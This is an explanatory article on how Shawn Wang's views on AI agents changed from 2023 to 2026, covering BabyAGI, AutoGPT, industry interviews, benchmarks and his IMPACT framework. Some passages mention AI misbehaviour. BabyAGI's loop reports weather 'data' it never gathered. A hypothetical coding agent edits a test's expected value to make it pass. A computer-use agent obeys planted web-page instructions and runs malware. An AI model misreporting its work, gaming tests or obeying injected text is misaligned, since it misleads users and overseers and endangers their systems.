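# Shawn Wang (swyx) on AI agents: how his views changed from 2023 to 2026

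## Why did Wang call agents the next killer app in 2023?

Shawn Wang, who publishes under the name swyx, is a Singaporean writer, software developer and conference organiser in San Francisco. Since 2023 much of his work has concerned AI agents, systems in which a language model acts towards a goal. The people who build them still dispute exactly what counts as an agent, and Wang has changed his mind about agents more than once. In April 2023 he called autonomous agents the next "killer app" of AI, meaning a use so attractive that it persuades people to adopt the technology behind it. By spring 2024 he had doubts about agents, and even about the word "agent".

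Wang worked in finance and then developer relations before moving to AI. *swyx*, his profile on the website of his conference, AI Engineer, lists jobs as a derivatives trader at Standard Chartered and an equities analyst at Balyasny, a year of learning to program in 2017, and later jobs at Netlify, Amazon Web Services, Temporal and Airbyte. At Temporal he promoted a way of writing long, multi-step programs so that they don't fail when a service they depend on stops responding. Anyone running an agent for hours will face a similar problem.

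Wang started Latent Space as a newsletter in 2022 and added a podcast, co-hosted with Alessio Fanelli, in 2023, according to Latent Space's *By and for AI engineers*. Its audience is what Wang calls AI engineers, software engineers who build products on existing AI models instead of training models. He also founded the AI Engineer conferences with Benjamin Dunphy. Wang says on his personal site that Latent Space has more than 200,000 subscribers across all channels and that more than 15,000 engineers have attended the conferences in person. He takes sponsorship and invests in AI and developer-tool companies, and in September 2025 he joined Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, so he had a stake in the success of agents when he made his later judgements about them.

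### From a language model to an agent

A language model is trained on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next. By itself, it only takes in and returns text, so it cannot look up today's news or edit a file. Tool use makes such tasks possible. The program around the model lists outside functions in the prompt, such as search, a browser or a code runner. When the model's reply names one of them and supplies an input, the program runs the function and pastes the result into the next prompt.

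In April 2023, LangChain, a company whose open-source library links such calls together, described the usual agent as a loop. The user sets a task. The model writes a "thought" about what to do and then an action, the program returns an observation, and the cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. Yao and colleagues had proposed this pattern in 2022 under the name ReAct.

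That spring, two open-source projects ran GPT models in a similar loop, with much larger goals. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. In his original demonstration, its goal was to develop and run businesses to increase the user's net worth. Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle, released BabyAGI on 2 April. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wanted to automate the whole company. By 21 April, AutoGPT had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, more than the programming language Go, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*.

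BabyAGI is the easier of the two to follow, since its first version had fewer than 150 lines of code. In LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, the goal is to write a weather report for San Francisco today. The program starts with a single task, "Make a todo list", and then loops through four parts.

1. **Context.** The program searches its store of completed work for up to five entries close in meaning to the goal, and puts them in the prompt.
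2. **Execution.** The model receives the goal, the context and one task, and writes a result, which the program saves.
3. **Task creation.** Another prompt supplies that result and the unfinished tasks, and asks for new tasks that do not overlap with them.
4. **Prioritisation.** A last prompt asks the model to tidy and reorder the list without removing anything. The program takes the top task and starts again.

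The guide's opening lines accurately describe BabyAGI as able to "generate and pretend to execute tasks". In the third step, the program reported that San Francisco was about 65 degrees Fahrenheit with clear skies, "according to the data I have gathered", but it had no way to gather data. LangChain's *BabyAGI with Tools* describes the earlier execution step as just a model "which made stuff up" and replaces it with an agent that has tools.

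A search tool helped less than one might expect. In the example run in LangChain's *BabyAGI*, the first step returned a sunny day, 70 degrees, light winds and low humidity, which was roughly the short report the user had asked for. Nothing in the loop compared results with the goal, so the program carried on. It looked up the past month's average wind speed twice and got two different answers, 3.2 and 2.7 metres per second. When it was given the task of creating a graph, it wrote a sentence describing one. After ten steps, writing the report was not among the remaining tasks.

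The design may be part of the trouble. In the Python guide's code, the context step retrieves the names of earlier tasks but not their results, so a later prompt can list "check the temperature" as done without giving the temperature. AutoGPT, by contrast, chose only its next action each time. LangChain's developers thought BabyAGI's longer plans might help on complex jobs because their ordinary agents sometimes lost track of the objective after a few steps, but they called that evidence anecdotal.

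### The argument of the essay

Wang wrote Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* when both projects were about two weeks old. He argued that GPT models are a general-purpose technology and that every such technology needs a killer app, as personal computing had needed the spreadsheet VisiCalc. He thought AI already had four, each an opportunity worth more than $100 million: text generation for writers, where Jasper had gone from nothing to $75 million of annual recurring revenue in two years; image generation for people who are not artists; "copilots" that assist knowledge workers; and conversation, with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. He considered autonomous agents the fifth.

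Wang didn't apply that test to agents, and he gave no revenue or market size for them. He pointed instead to the attention they were getting (AutoGPT was trending first on both Twitter and GitHub) and to extensions the community had built in two weeks for tasks like market research and scientific literature review. He also said that neither project involved any new machine learning. His case therefore rests on two other arguments, one about how AI had developed and one about why software is valuable.

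The historical argument runs through five capabilities, in rough order of arrival:

- **Metacognition**, by which Wang meant better reasoning through prompting alone. Kojima and colleagues had found in 2022 that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt sharply raised GPT-3's benchmark scores.
- **External memory**, which lets a program fetch private or recent documents that the model never learned from.
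- **Browser automation.** Sharif Shameem had demonstrated GPT-3 buying AirPods through Chrome in 2021, and Nat Friedman's NatBot later made a restaurant reservation from one instruction.
- **Tool making and tool use**, including web search, running code that the model has written, and calls from one model to another.
- **Planning**, together with reflection on mistakes and the ordering of tasks.

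Wang identified planning as the new capability by breaking BabyAGI into its parts. Its context and task-creation parts drew on reasoning and memory, and its execution part drew on browsers and tools. None of these older capabilities covered the remaining part, prioritisation. In the same passage, Wang cited the "Sparks of AGI" paper, which had singled out planning as a notable weakness of GPT-4, the best model then available. He concluded that reliable planning would probably have to wait for better foundation models. BabyAGI's prioritiser was a short prompt asking for a reordered list. The headline's claim that the fifth killer app "is here" therefore makes more sense as a forecast.

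Wang also argued that automation is valuable because everyone is short of time. It frees time and lets one person produce more by running things in parallel. He cited the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's line that civilisation advances as people can do more without thinking about it, and ranked the products of the day by how much they could do without the user's attention. ChatGPT did nothing without a prompt. AutoGPT by default needed a goal and then a "yes" before each step, which is less work than writing replies. Its "continuous" modes needed no approval. Wang thought the ultimate goal was clearly full autonomy, with as much trust and reliability as possible.

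Wang's argument depends mostly on the qualification about trust, because an agent that someone has to watch saves little of that person's time. He wrote in the same passage that the continuous modes were "very likely to go wrong" and needed close monitoring. By his own theory of value, then, AutoGPT in April 2023 was not yet worth much when it ran alone.

### How much caution was in it

Wang included some of his reservations in the argument itself. Besides warning about continuous modes, he compared agents with self-driving cars, for which the Society of Automotive Engineers had defined levels of autonomy. He thought agents in 2023 were about where self-driving cars were in 2015. Products such as Copilot had some intelligence, but the user was still in control. He also distinguished agents that extend a person's agency from algorithms that replace it, and expected that efforts to favour such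 agents would sometimes fail.

Wang's more striking safety remarks are short notes after the main essay, listed under headings for predictions and for observations that he "couldn't put anywhere". One reads, in full, "Safety - no more AGI off switch with autonomous agents". An open letter had just called for a six-month pause on training more powerful models. Wang suggested that this was the wrong kind of pause, and wondered whether to pause fleets of AI workers instead, until their "constitutions" (written principles for behaviour) and the means of observing them were extremely well developed. He noted that agents must solve prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it reads, such as a web page, as if they came from the user. He added that asking for confirmation before destructive actions is easy, but that it is sometimes unclear which actions are destructive.

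Wang gave no reasoning with these notes, so they shouldn't be read as a worked-out position. The off-switch line is the hardest to assess. In 2023, AutoGPT relied on paid calls to OpenAI, so the user could stop the program and OpenAI could refuse the calls. The worry is stronger if agents run on free models that no company controls, and the investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn at the time that this might become possible. In the same article, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni said he could easily imagine such systems becoming difficult to control, though he thought the most immediate danger was an accidental large bill. Wang's unease was fairly common among people who looked closely at agents that month. Sequoia Capital, a venture firm with good reason to like the trend, reported that agents repeated one task in a loop or got stuck after inventing a step.

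### Rickard's ten years

The engineer Matt Rickard looked at the same projects and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In *Autonomous LLM Agents Are At Least 10 Years Out*, he listed nine things that full autonomy still lacked. Several concerned the model, including reliable translation of plain-language requests into actions and a more robust method than prompt engineering. Most concerned the systems around it. Agents needed a sandbox, because model-written code is unsafe to run; an authorisation layer to control what an agent may do; workflow systems that stay fast and debuggable when the steps change as they run; ways to recover from failure; better environments for actions; and many more services with APIs.

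The remaining item was cost. Rickard calculated that a prompt of 8,000 tokens at $0.05 per thousand costs $0.40, so an agent sending one prompt a second through a working year of 2,087 hours would cost $3,005,280. The arithmetic is right, but one prompt a second is an extreme rate. At one prompt every thirty seconds, the agent would cost about $100,000 a year, the same as an employee, which makes cost a much less decisive objection.

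Rickard also used the self-driving comparison, and his timeline was close to Wang's. Wang expected people to hand over some steering, then monitoring, then fallback "in the next decade", which puts anything like full autonomy near 2033. Rickard's estimate of "at least 10 years" puts it in 2033 or later. They differed about what to call the years in between. Wang used the name of the final stage for the whole progression, while Rickard pointed to the lane-assist in a base-model Honda Civic as something already valuable and recommended building towards autonomy piece by piece. Others expected faster progress. In *On AutoGPT*, Zvi thought it reasonable to expect several large jumps in capability as memory, prioritisation and monitoring improved, even without fundamental advances in AI.

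### The forecasts in late 2026

AutoGPT itself did not become a killer app. Its team now labels the original program "Classic" and unsupported, describes it as an experiment whose initial research phase is over, and sends users to a newer platform. VIPS's *AutoGPT (Original 2023)*, an entry in an engineering-education catalogue, describes the script as unreliable and expensive but says it "proved the category". BabyAGI's first script is also archived, and VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)* describes it mainly as a teaching example. Wang's forecasts were about agents in general, which have done far better than either program.

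In his rough notes, Wang predicted "AI Agent platforms". These exist, and AutoGPT is now the name of one, which offers an agent builder and a Slack agent that runs meetings and answers helpdesk questions. That prediction was safe, but his guess that Zapier and Fixie were well placed to benefit was more specific. When the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wanted the strongest setups for testing agents in 2026, it chose Claude Code and Codex CLI, which the model makers Anthropic and OpenAI build themselves.

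The forecast about handing over control is more demanding, and the Remote Labor Index is a good measure of it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. By The Decoder's count, there are 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a new high of 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That figure predates Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

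In his three stages, Wang expected people to give up steering first, and in tests like this one they largely have. The agent gets the client's brief, a computer with more than thirty professional applications and up to 24 hours. Ordinary use is moving the same way, at least in programming, where Anthropic (2026) observed tasks shifting from assisted work in its chat application to more automated workflows. AI Engineer recounts a small example from Wang's own staff. After he connected Devin to the design program Figma, his designer could turn designs into a working website and keep revising it while Wang slept.

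Monitoring has proved harder to delegate to AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, where it matched the human acceptance rate of about 3%. But the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge can miss flaws that are visible only in the underlying files. For example, one GPT-5.5 deliverable included an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, but the 3D model that should have produced the picture was crude and untextured. A critic agent that sent work back for revision improved the results. These tests predate Fable 5.2, so the gap may have narrowed.

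The evidence from whole jobs is mixed on fallback, where the system copes with its own failures. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, and reported an average of 65% for the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. Tests on freelance projects may also overstate what agents can do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argued that the tasks in such benchmarks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) called the newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual computer work, and found its remaining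 gaps harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. With more than six years of Wang's decade left, his forecast looks on course, and progress may even be faster than he predicted.

Rickard's decade isn't over either, but parts of the list are out of date. Sandboxes are now routine; the Center's agents, for example, worked inside a virtual machine. They also operated ordinary applications by taking screenshots and clicking, so the lack of programming interfaces matters less than Rickard expected, although the Center still counts computer use among agents' weakest skills. Rickard's question about cost is still open. The Center capped spending at $150 a project for Fable 5. If every project had reached the cap, each acceptable piece of work would have cost about $950, more than the average freelance fee.

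Wang placed "many-AIs-per-human" in the decade after the handover, which would begin around 2033. His rough notes also listed "AI Agent fleets", without a date, and said they would be especially suited to read-only work. His newsletter AI News, which condenses discussion from several online communities into a digest, is a modest example of such work. In a January 2025 biography, Wang called it 99% created by research agents. The Center for AI Safety's pairing of a worker agent with a critic is another small step toward fleets. Wang expected one person to run many agents only once people trusted them, and the Center still needs human judges to decide whether a client would accept the agents' freelance work.

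## What made him doubt agents, and what changed his mind?

In October 2023, six months after his essay, Wang and Fanelli interviewed Kanjun Qiu for the Latent Space episode *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)*. Qiu's company, Imbue, had just raised $200 million to build agents that can reason. Its programmers had several agents of their own, including one that fixed type errors and one that wrote tests. Wang asked which had been the most and least successful. "The agents don't work," Qiu said, except those that did something very small and specific, such as changing the colour of a button on a website. Wang also asked her whether agents would ever get past small jobs.

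That line is Qiu's, though the episode's title makes it easy to mistake for Wang's view. Startups had raised money on the idea that coding agents could go well beyond buttons, and Wang himself feared an "unknown asymptote ceiling", a level that agents would approach but never pass. Qiu replied that Imbue had definitely run into one.

### Qiu's diagnosis

Qiu mostly blamed weak reasoning, by which she meant more than solving puzzles. An agent has to revise its plans as it works, much as someone writing an essay notices that one part needs more research, does the research, and then rearranges the outline. It also has to judge how sure it is about a flight before booking it, and whether the risk justifies interrupting the user with a question. Qiu thought models were poor at this partly because people seldom spell out their reasoning on the internet, so Imbue generated its own training examples.

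Another cause was a leaky abstraction. An abstraction lets a programmer use something without knowing how it works, such as a function that sorts a list. It leaks when the hidden details cause trouble anyway. A language model's text varies from run to run and shifts with small changes to the prompt, so a programmer can't rely on it the way they would on an ordinary function. Qiu guessed that half or more of Imbue's work went into this problem, which remains even when a model reasons well.

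These weaknesses matter because people expect a lot from something they delegate to. Qiu had found that an agent that works 50% of the time is annoying to use, and that a better interface helps only slightly. Reliability is harder to achieve on long tasks. If each step of a ten-step job succeeds 95% of the time and any failure ruins the job, the agent finishes about 60% of its jobs. To finish 99%, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

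Qiu described the problem as serious but solvable. She said that a "pile of hacks", such as having models criticise each other, helped a lot. She also had a commercial reason to describe it this way, because she hoped to sell other builders the tools that Imbue had made for itself.

### The word or the technology?

In March 2024, Wang said he had advised people to take "agents" off their titles because the word was "so diluted" that it no longer stood for anything. He later reversed that advice. He was talking to David Luan, a former vice-president of engineering at OpenAI, in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. Luan ran Adept, which built agents that operate office software by looking at the screen and clicking. Wang also said many venture capitalists wouldn't touch an agent startup. Fanelli, an investor himself, thought some were put off by the $400 million Adept had needed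 and preferred companies that added AI to an existing product.

Luan had just made a similar complaint, that people were applying the word "agent" to chatbots and to anything that makes a single function call. He defined an agent as something that takes a goal and completes a workflow of several steps correctly, in the minimum number of steps. This definition excludes chatbots, but strictly it also excludes any agent that takes a detour or gets the job wrong. It works better as a standard for a good agent, and it suited a company whose customers were large businesses.

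Luan cared so much about reliability because of those customers. He said that many impressive agent demos worked about 60% of the time when people tried them. One of Adept's own workflows dispatched real trucks, and at that success rate it would waste money and drivers' time. Luan added that when an agent fails, it often stalls without producing a wrong result, so a person can take over. If that is true, those failures do much less harm than wrong results would.

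Wang then asked whether builders have to trade generality for reliability. A company can make an agent more dependable, cheaper and faster by limiting the jobs it accepts, and he thought companies were tempted to do this. Luan agreed that the trade-off exists for anyone already getting the most out of current methods, but said most teams weren't there yet and could improve both. Luan's own approach was to treat each new use as a data collection problem. Wang wasn't fully satisfied, saying that tuning a good base model for each customer "doesn't look like AGI to me".

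His other remarks from that spring confirm that he doubted both the label and the technology. In a Latent Space compilation of his appearances elsewhere, he said that AutoGPT and BabyAGI had promised general intelligence and that people were discovering "you cannot engineer your way to AGI". He thought the improvement had to come from the models. He called Devin the most advanced agent anyone had seen, but thought it probably worked badly in practice, or was too slow and expensive compared with its launch video. Asked when fully autonomous coding agents would arrive, he joked that they were "perpetually five years away", and disclosed that he had supported companies building them.

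Even so, he thought "vertical" agents, which do one kind of work such as compliance or financial research, had turned out much better than general ones, and he wanted more engineers to build them. He said users don't really care whether a product is called an agent if it takes over tasks they find boring. He also warned against dismissing general agents, because new models could read a screen. The phrase "brief cold front", from the same compilation, refers to trouble at two well-funded model companies, Inflection and Stability AI, not to agents.

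He had already named the kind of advance that might help. In Latent Space's *Top 5 Research Trends* (2024), recorded on 1 March, he ranked "long inference", which means letting a model work on an answer for much longer, first among research directions. He argued that AI companies had already scaled up model size and training data, and that a three-month training run could not grow into a thirty-year one. But models still spent only a fraction of a second answering, he said, and that could grow to hours or days. To use that time well, a model would need to plan well, an ability he had described as missing in his 2023 essay. Six months later, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

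### From winter to the "year of agents"

*The Winds of AI Winter* (Latent Space, July 2024) was the gloomiest text of the period. An "AI winter" is a time when interest in AI and funding for it collapse, as they have before. The essay listed a quarter's worth of disappointments and described an industry dynamic that was "at best dishonest". Most of the disappointments had nothing to do with agents, such as McDonald's cancelling a drive-through experiment, but two did. Critics had partly debunked Devin, the year's most hyped demo, and Amazon had hired Luan and part of his team from Adept after Adept said on the podcast that it was "completely sold out". In a footnote, the essay answers the complaint that AI has no killer app with "We count four so far" and calls the post that counted them old. Wang's 2023 essay had counted agents as the fifth. The omission may just be loose wording, but it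 is consistent with the essay's pessimism.

Wang was more hopeful in conversation that month. In Latent Space's *The Winds of AI Winter (Q2 Four Wars Recap)* (2024), he called the market for agent tooling probably the biggest thing he had missed in his framework for following the industry. He still spoke conditionally ("If you believe in the agent's future"), and he disclosed an investment in Browserbase, which supplies web browsers to agents. He also answered his own complaint about Devin's cost. According to his charts, the price of a given level of model ability was falling tenfold every four months, so a startup could launch a product that lost money, collect attention and user data, and wait for it to become viable.

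Latent Space's *Agent Engineering*, the companion essay to his 2025 keynote, gives a slightly different history. It puts the low point between autumn 2023 and spring 2024 and says the "winds" blew until the conversation with Luan, though the winter essay came about four months after that conversation. It credits the recovery to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that powered popular coding agents, then o1, and finally OpenAI's first agent products, Operator and Deep Research, in early 2025.

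Wang was still not fully convinced in January 2025. In a crossover episode with the Techmeme Ride Home podcast, he was "fairly skeptical" that 2025 would be the year of agents (Latent Space, 2025). He thought the people repeating that slogan were mostly hoping, and compared it with "the year of Linux on the desktop", which enthusiasts had long predicted in vain. But he saw measurable progress, and expected agents to take ten years to develop, a "slow cook" like that of self-driving cars.

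### The reasons he gave in February 2025

A few weeks later, he opened a conference devoted to agents. In *Why Agent Engineering*, Wang (2025) admitted that he and Fanelli had been "pretty skeptical" and recalled their advice to drop the word "agent" from branding. "Now we tell them to put it back on," he said. He then briefly gave the reasons agents worked now but had not a year or two earlier.

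The first three, better reasoning, better tool use and better tools, can be checked against Qiu's diagnosis. On reasoning, models like o1 directly address her main complaint. On tool use, the companion essay cites OpenAI's "structured output", which makes a model's reply follow a format the programmer specifies, so the program reading it doesn't break. That fixes one leak in the abstraction, but a correctly formatted request can still book the wrong date. For better tools, Wang cited the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic that lets a developer connect a tool once and use it with many AI applications. MCP gives an agent access to more tools but doesn't make it choose well among them. Only two months earlier, in a year-end Latent Space review, Wang had classed tool use as "emerging", though he wondered whether it was already more mature.

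He also said that the cost of GPT-4-level intelligence had fallen a thousandfold in eighteen months. His year-end figures showed a somewhat smaller fall. The price was $40–50 per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) at the start of 2024 and about 7.5 cents at the end, a drop by a factor of roughly 530 to 670 in one year. A fall this large matters for agents, which may call a model hundreds of times on one job. But he measured intelligence by a model's rating on a site where people vote for the better of two chat replies, and two models with equal ratings may differ greatly in how often they finish a ten-step task.

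Competition among labs was another reason. Wang estimated that OpenAI's market share had dropped from 95% to 50% in two years, without saying which market he meant. The success of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in coding agents is better evidence that competition helped, because builders could switch to a model that suited the work. He also mentioned trends such as faster hardware, charging customers for outcomes, and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which he said he had "zero experience".

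None of this included a success rate from an agent in real use, which was needed to address Luan's 60% figure. Wang instead showed a chart of model capabilities approaching human baselines and named the uses he thought had found a market. He took two of them, coding and customer support, from a talk by Barry Zhang of Anthropic, and added deep research, in which an agent reads many sources and writes a report.

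He also asked people to stop demonstrating agents that book flights. He said he wanted to book his own flights and order his own groceries, and the audience applauded. More reliable agents would not answer this objection, because it is about preference. In the January episode, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison had given more practical objections. Willison said that Google's flight search already takes seconds, and that he wants to see the options because there are airlines he won't fly with at any price. He also distrusted agents that spend money, because text that a model reads can mislead it. Soon after Anthropic released an agent that could operate a computer, someone showed it a web page with instructions to download and run a program, and the agent ran the program, which was malware.

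### ChatGPT's growth and the billion users

Wang ended the keynote with a chart of ChatGPT's weekly users. He said ChatGPT had not grown for a year because OpenAI had shipped no agentic models, and that the o1 models had then doubled its use. The companion essay attributes the renewed growth entirely to reasoning and agents.

ChatGPT's growth seems to have picked up around the time o1 appeared, but growth figures alone can't separate the effect of o1 from that of everything else OpenAI did in those months. Wong (2024), in *AI Summer or Winter?*, picked out ChatGPT's flat growth as a main point of Latent Space's mid-2024 review. Wang's figures imply about 200 million weekly users in September 2024, when o1 first appeared, and Reuters reported 300 million in December and more than 400 million in February. In December, OpenAI also opened web search to free users, and Apple built ChatGPT into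 the iPhone.

Other facts count against his explanation. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 200 million in August 2024, so use had already doubled without a reasoning model. The flat year Wang described may reflect another measure, such as visits to the website. Also, o1 was available only to paying subscribers, a small minority of users. Free users got their first reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025, three weeks before the keynote. Reasoning models may have attracted subscribers and publicity, but they can hardly account directly for most of the new users.

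From the same chart, Wang predicted that ChatGPT would have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. He believed the number had grown by a third in three months, a pace that would bring it to slightly more than a billion by December. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced 800 million in October 2025, and the company reported 900 million in February 2026. The forecast missed, though by a fairly small margin for a prediction that use would more than double in ten months. It was a poor test of his argument about agents, because people who only chat with ChatGPT also count as users.

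### The organiser's interest

Wang was selling a conference about agents when he announced that agents worked. He had turned away talks on several other subjects to make room for agents, and one reason he gave was that the previous year's most popular recordings had been about them. The conference drew more than fifteen applications for each speaking place. That demand was a good reason to hold the conference whether or not the technology was ready. The order of events also suggests that he chose the theme before he was convinced agents worked. The call for speakers, which listed branches of agent engineering, closed the day the January episode came out, and he was still a sceptic in that episode.

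He did try to limit hype. Most of the first applicants built agent frameworks for a living, while the audience wanted to know who was using agents in production. He therefore banned vendor pitches and recruited speakers from companies such as Bloomberg, LinkedIn and Jane Street. Vendors could appear only if they brought a customer to describe its own experience, as the software company Sourcegraph did with Booking.com. These rules made the talks more credible, but companies that had tried agents and given up still had little reason to come.

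His list of proven uses is easier to trust than his growth chart, because Willison, who had less at stake, supported some of it. Willison had spoken at Wang's conferences, but he was openly critical of agents in January, and he still said that coding agents were proven and that research assistants were beginning to be useful. The evidence for customer support was weaker, because Zhang's employer sells models to companies that build support agents, and Wang's example from the year before, of AI replacing 700 support workers at the payments company Klarna, was Klarna's own claim.

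## What are the six elements of IMPACT, and do they hold up?

IMPACT stands for intent, memory, planning, authority, control flow and tools. Wang compiled the list in early 2025 because he thought people couldn't argue usefully about agents while they meant different things by the word. In his keynote's companion essay on Latent Space, he also complained that people overrate whichever part of the subject they started from. According to one of his slides, machine learning specialists defined an agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it, while software engineers defined it as "LLM calls in a for loop". For AI engineers, the slide had three question marks.

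Wang wanted to describe how people already used the word "agent", as a dictionary does, rather than prescribe a use. Simon Willison had already collected evidence of that usage.

### From 211 replies to six letters

On 7 October 2024, Willison asked his Twitter followers to define "agent" in a single tweet and to like the replies that made sense to them. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, reported 211 definitions. Wang's essay gives "over 250" replies, and on stage he said 300. The total depends partly on which replies are counted, since they include jokes, a podcast link and second attempts by the same person.

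That December, Willison asked a Gemini model to group the replies by type of definition. The result, which he posted, has thirteen groups. The first six are about pursuing goals, using tools, letting the model direct the control flow, running for a long time, acting on a user's behalf, and completing multi-step tasks. The other seven include metaphors, business descriptions, and doubts about whether any definition is possible.

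Wang wrote that he read through the groupings and applied "human judgment". The six criteria he gave in the February keynote are Gemini's first six groups in the same order, so at that stage his judgement mostly consisted of choosing how many groups to keep. He didn't use an acronym, and he presented the criteria as alternatives, saying that a definition is "either about goals, it's about tools", and so on.

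IMPACT first appeared in the essay a few weeks later, most likely in late March 2025. Latent Space's *Sitemap* lists the essay after a March post on OpenAI's agents platform and before an April post on GPT-4.1, with only one other post between it and the March one.

Wang said that five of the letters "came naturally" and that only "intent" took some forcing. But two of the other terms had also changed since the keynote. "Long-running processes" had become long-running memory, and "multi-step task completion" had become multi-step planning. The keynote's terms described what agents do, whereas the essay's terms are abilities that might help them do it. A program can run for days without remembering much, and a fixed script can complete ten steps without planning any of them. Some of the quotations no longer fit their headings. Under memory, for example, Wang quotes Dan Jeffries, whose definition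 covers long-running, open-ended tasks but doesn't mention memory.

### The elements in one repair job

Suppose an online shop has a test that checks that a $50 order with 10% off comes to $45. The test fails because two functions each apply the discount, so the program returns $40.50. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the failing test and open a pull request, so that colleagues can review the change before it goes into the main code.

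*Intent*, in Wang's sense, includes the goal and a way to check whether the agent has met it. The developer wants correct prices, but an agent could "fix the failing test" by changing the expected answer to $40.50. An evaluation, or "eval", could catch this by confirming that the test is unchanged and that the other pricing tests still pass. BabyAGI had a goal but no such check. Wang warns in his slides that agents "fall to the level of your evals", and he chose the word "intent" because "instructions" seemed too narrow without evals.

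*Memory* keeps a long job coherent and lets an agent improve with experience. Here the agent needs to remember that it has already tried changing how prices are rounded, or it may try that again. On its next job, the agent would benefit from knowing that the shop's tests only run when a database is switched on. Wang was particularly interested in agents that save methods as well as facts. One of his examples was Voyager, which plays Minecraft and saves programs that worked so it can reuse them.

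*Planning* means working out the steps and changing them when necessary. Wang thought the best current practice was a plan the user can edit, and he named Devin and deep research as products where this worked well. A plan for the discount might be to reproduce the failure, trace the price through the code, make the repair, run every test and open the pull request. If the agent proposes to rewrite the whole checkout, the developer can delete that step before the agent wastes time on it. An agent with no plan might remove the discount from the first function it finds, and only later discover that wholesale orders depend on that function.

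*Authority* is the permission and trust to act on someone's behalf. The developer asked for a proposal, so the agent may edit a copy of the code and open a pull request, but it may not merge the change or put it into the live shop. With too much authority, it could change what customers pay before anyone has reviewed the code. With too little, it becomes what Wang calls a "stutter-step" agent, which asks for confirmation before every external action. He thought people tired of these agents quickly, and noted that the coding product Windsurf had needed clever ways to exempt some actions from approval. He thought it was enough to trust agents that mostly read and verify their results, but that large companies would need more safeguards.

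Wang uses *control flow* to mean that the model decides at least some of what happens next. If the first repair fails, the model can choose to inspect the code that called the function, whereas a script that always reads the test, requests one patch and runs the test again would stop. Wang quotes LangChain co-founder Harrison Chase, who wrote that an application is more agentic the more the model decides its control flow, so by Chase's standard being an agent is a matter of degree.

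Wang says *tools* are the element everyone agrees on. He singles out search, sandboxes for running code, and browsers. The repair needs tools to read and edit files, run tests and open the pull request. Without them, the model could only suggest a fix for the developer to copy.

### What Weng's formula and TRIM leave out

Wang compared his list with two shorter definitions. The first comes from an influential guide to agents that Lilian Weng wrote in June 2023, when she was at OpenAI. Wang quotes its formula as "LLM + memory + planning skills + tool use". The second is OpenAI's own working definition, presented on the first day of Wang's 2025 conference. It describes an application in which a model has instructions and tools and works inside a runtime, the program that keeps it going. Wang rearranged these parts to spell TRIM.

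| Element | Term in the keynote | Wang's rank | Weng's formula | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Goals | 2 | No | Instructions, but no evals |
| Memory | Long-running processes | 5 | Yes | No |
| Planning | Multi-step task completion | 4 | Yes | No |
| Authority | Delegated authority | 6 | No | No |
| Control flow | Control flow | 3 | Assumed | Partly, through the runtime |
| Tools | Tools | 1 | Yes | Yes |

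An agent built to Weng's formula could trace the double discount and remember its failed attempts. But the formula has no term for what counts as success or for whether the agent may merge its own repair. Wang said Weng took prompts and the running of the loop for granted. His criticism is accurate for the formula but a little too harsh for the guide as a whole, where Weng calls the model the agent's "core controller" and includes reflection on past mistakes under planning. Reflection would help the agent notice that a repair had failed, but it wouldn't help much if the agent had misunderstood the goal and accepted $40.50 as correct.

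In TRIM, the developer's request counts as instructions, and the runtime lets the agent continue after a failed attempt. The definition doesn't require a plan that the developer can edit, a note about the database or a rule about merging. This may be because OpenAI wrote it for a software library, which can provide the basic parts and leave each developer to decide what to remember and what to permit. Wang still thought the definition deserved attention, because OpenAI was going to build on it.

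Both definitions name the model, but IMPACT has no letter for it. Wang includes it under "LLMs with tools", but someone who knows only the acronym could miss it. The same six elements might work well with a strong model and badly with a weak one, and Wang listed better models first when he explained why agents had improved.

Wang was one of the people who answered Willison in October 2024. His definition was "agent = llm + memory + planning + tools + while loop", which is Weng's formula with a loop added. The clearest additions since then are intent and authority, and he seems to have got both from reading other people's definitions.

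### How good is the ranking?

The essay lists the elements in "rough descending order of commonality/importance", from tools to authority. The order makes more sense as a ranking by commonality than by importance, because an element can be rare in definitions and still matter a great deal. Wang evidently thinks this about authority, since he ranks it last but calls trust "the most overlooked element".

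Wang gives no tally, but Gemini's summary allows a rough check of his ranking. Its first six headings quote 34 replies: nine for tools, eight for goals, five for control flow, and four each for long-running work, acting on a user's behalf and multi-step tasks. Wang ranks the top three in the same order. The other three are tied, so the counts give no reason to rank planning above memory or memory above authority.

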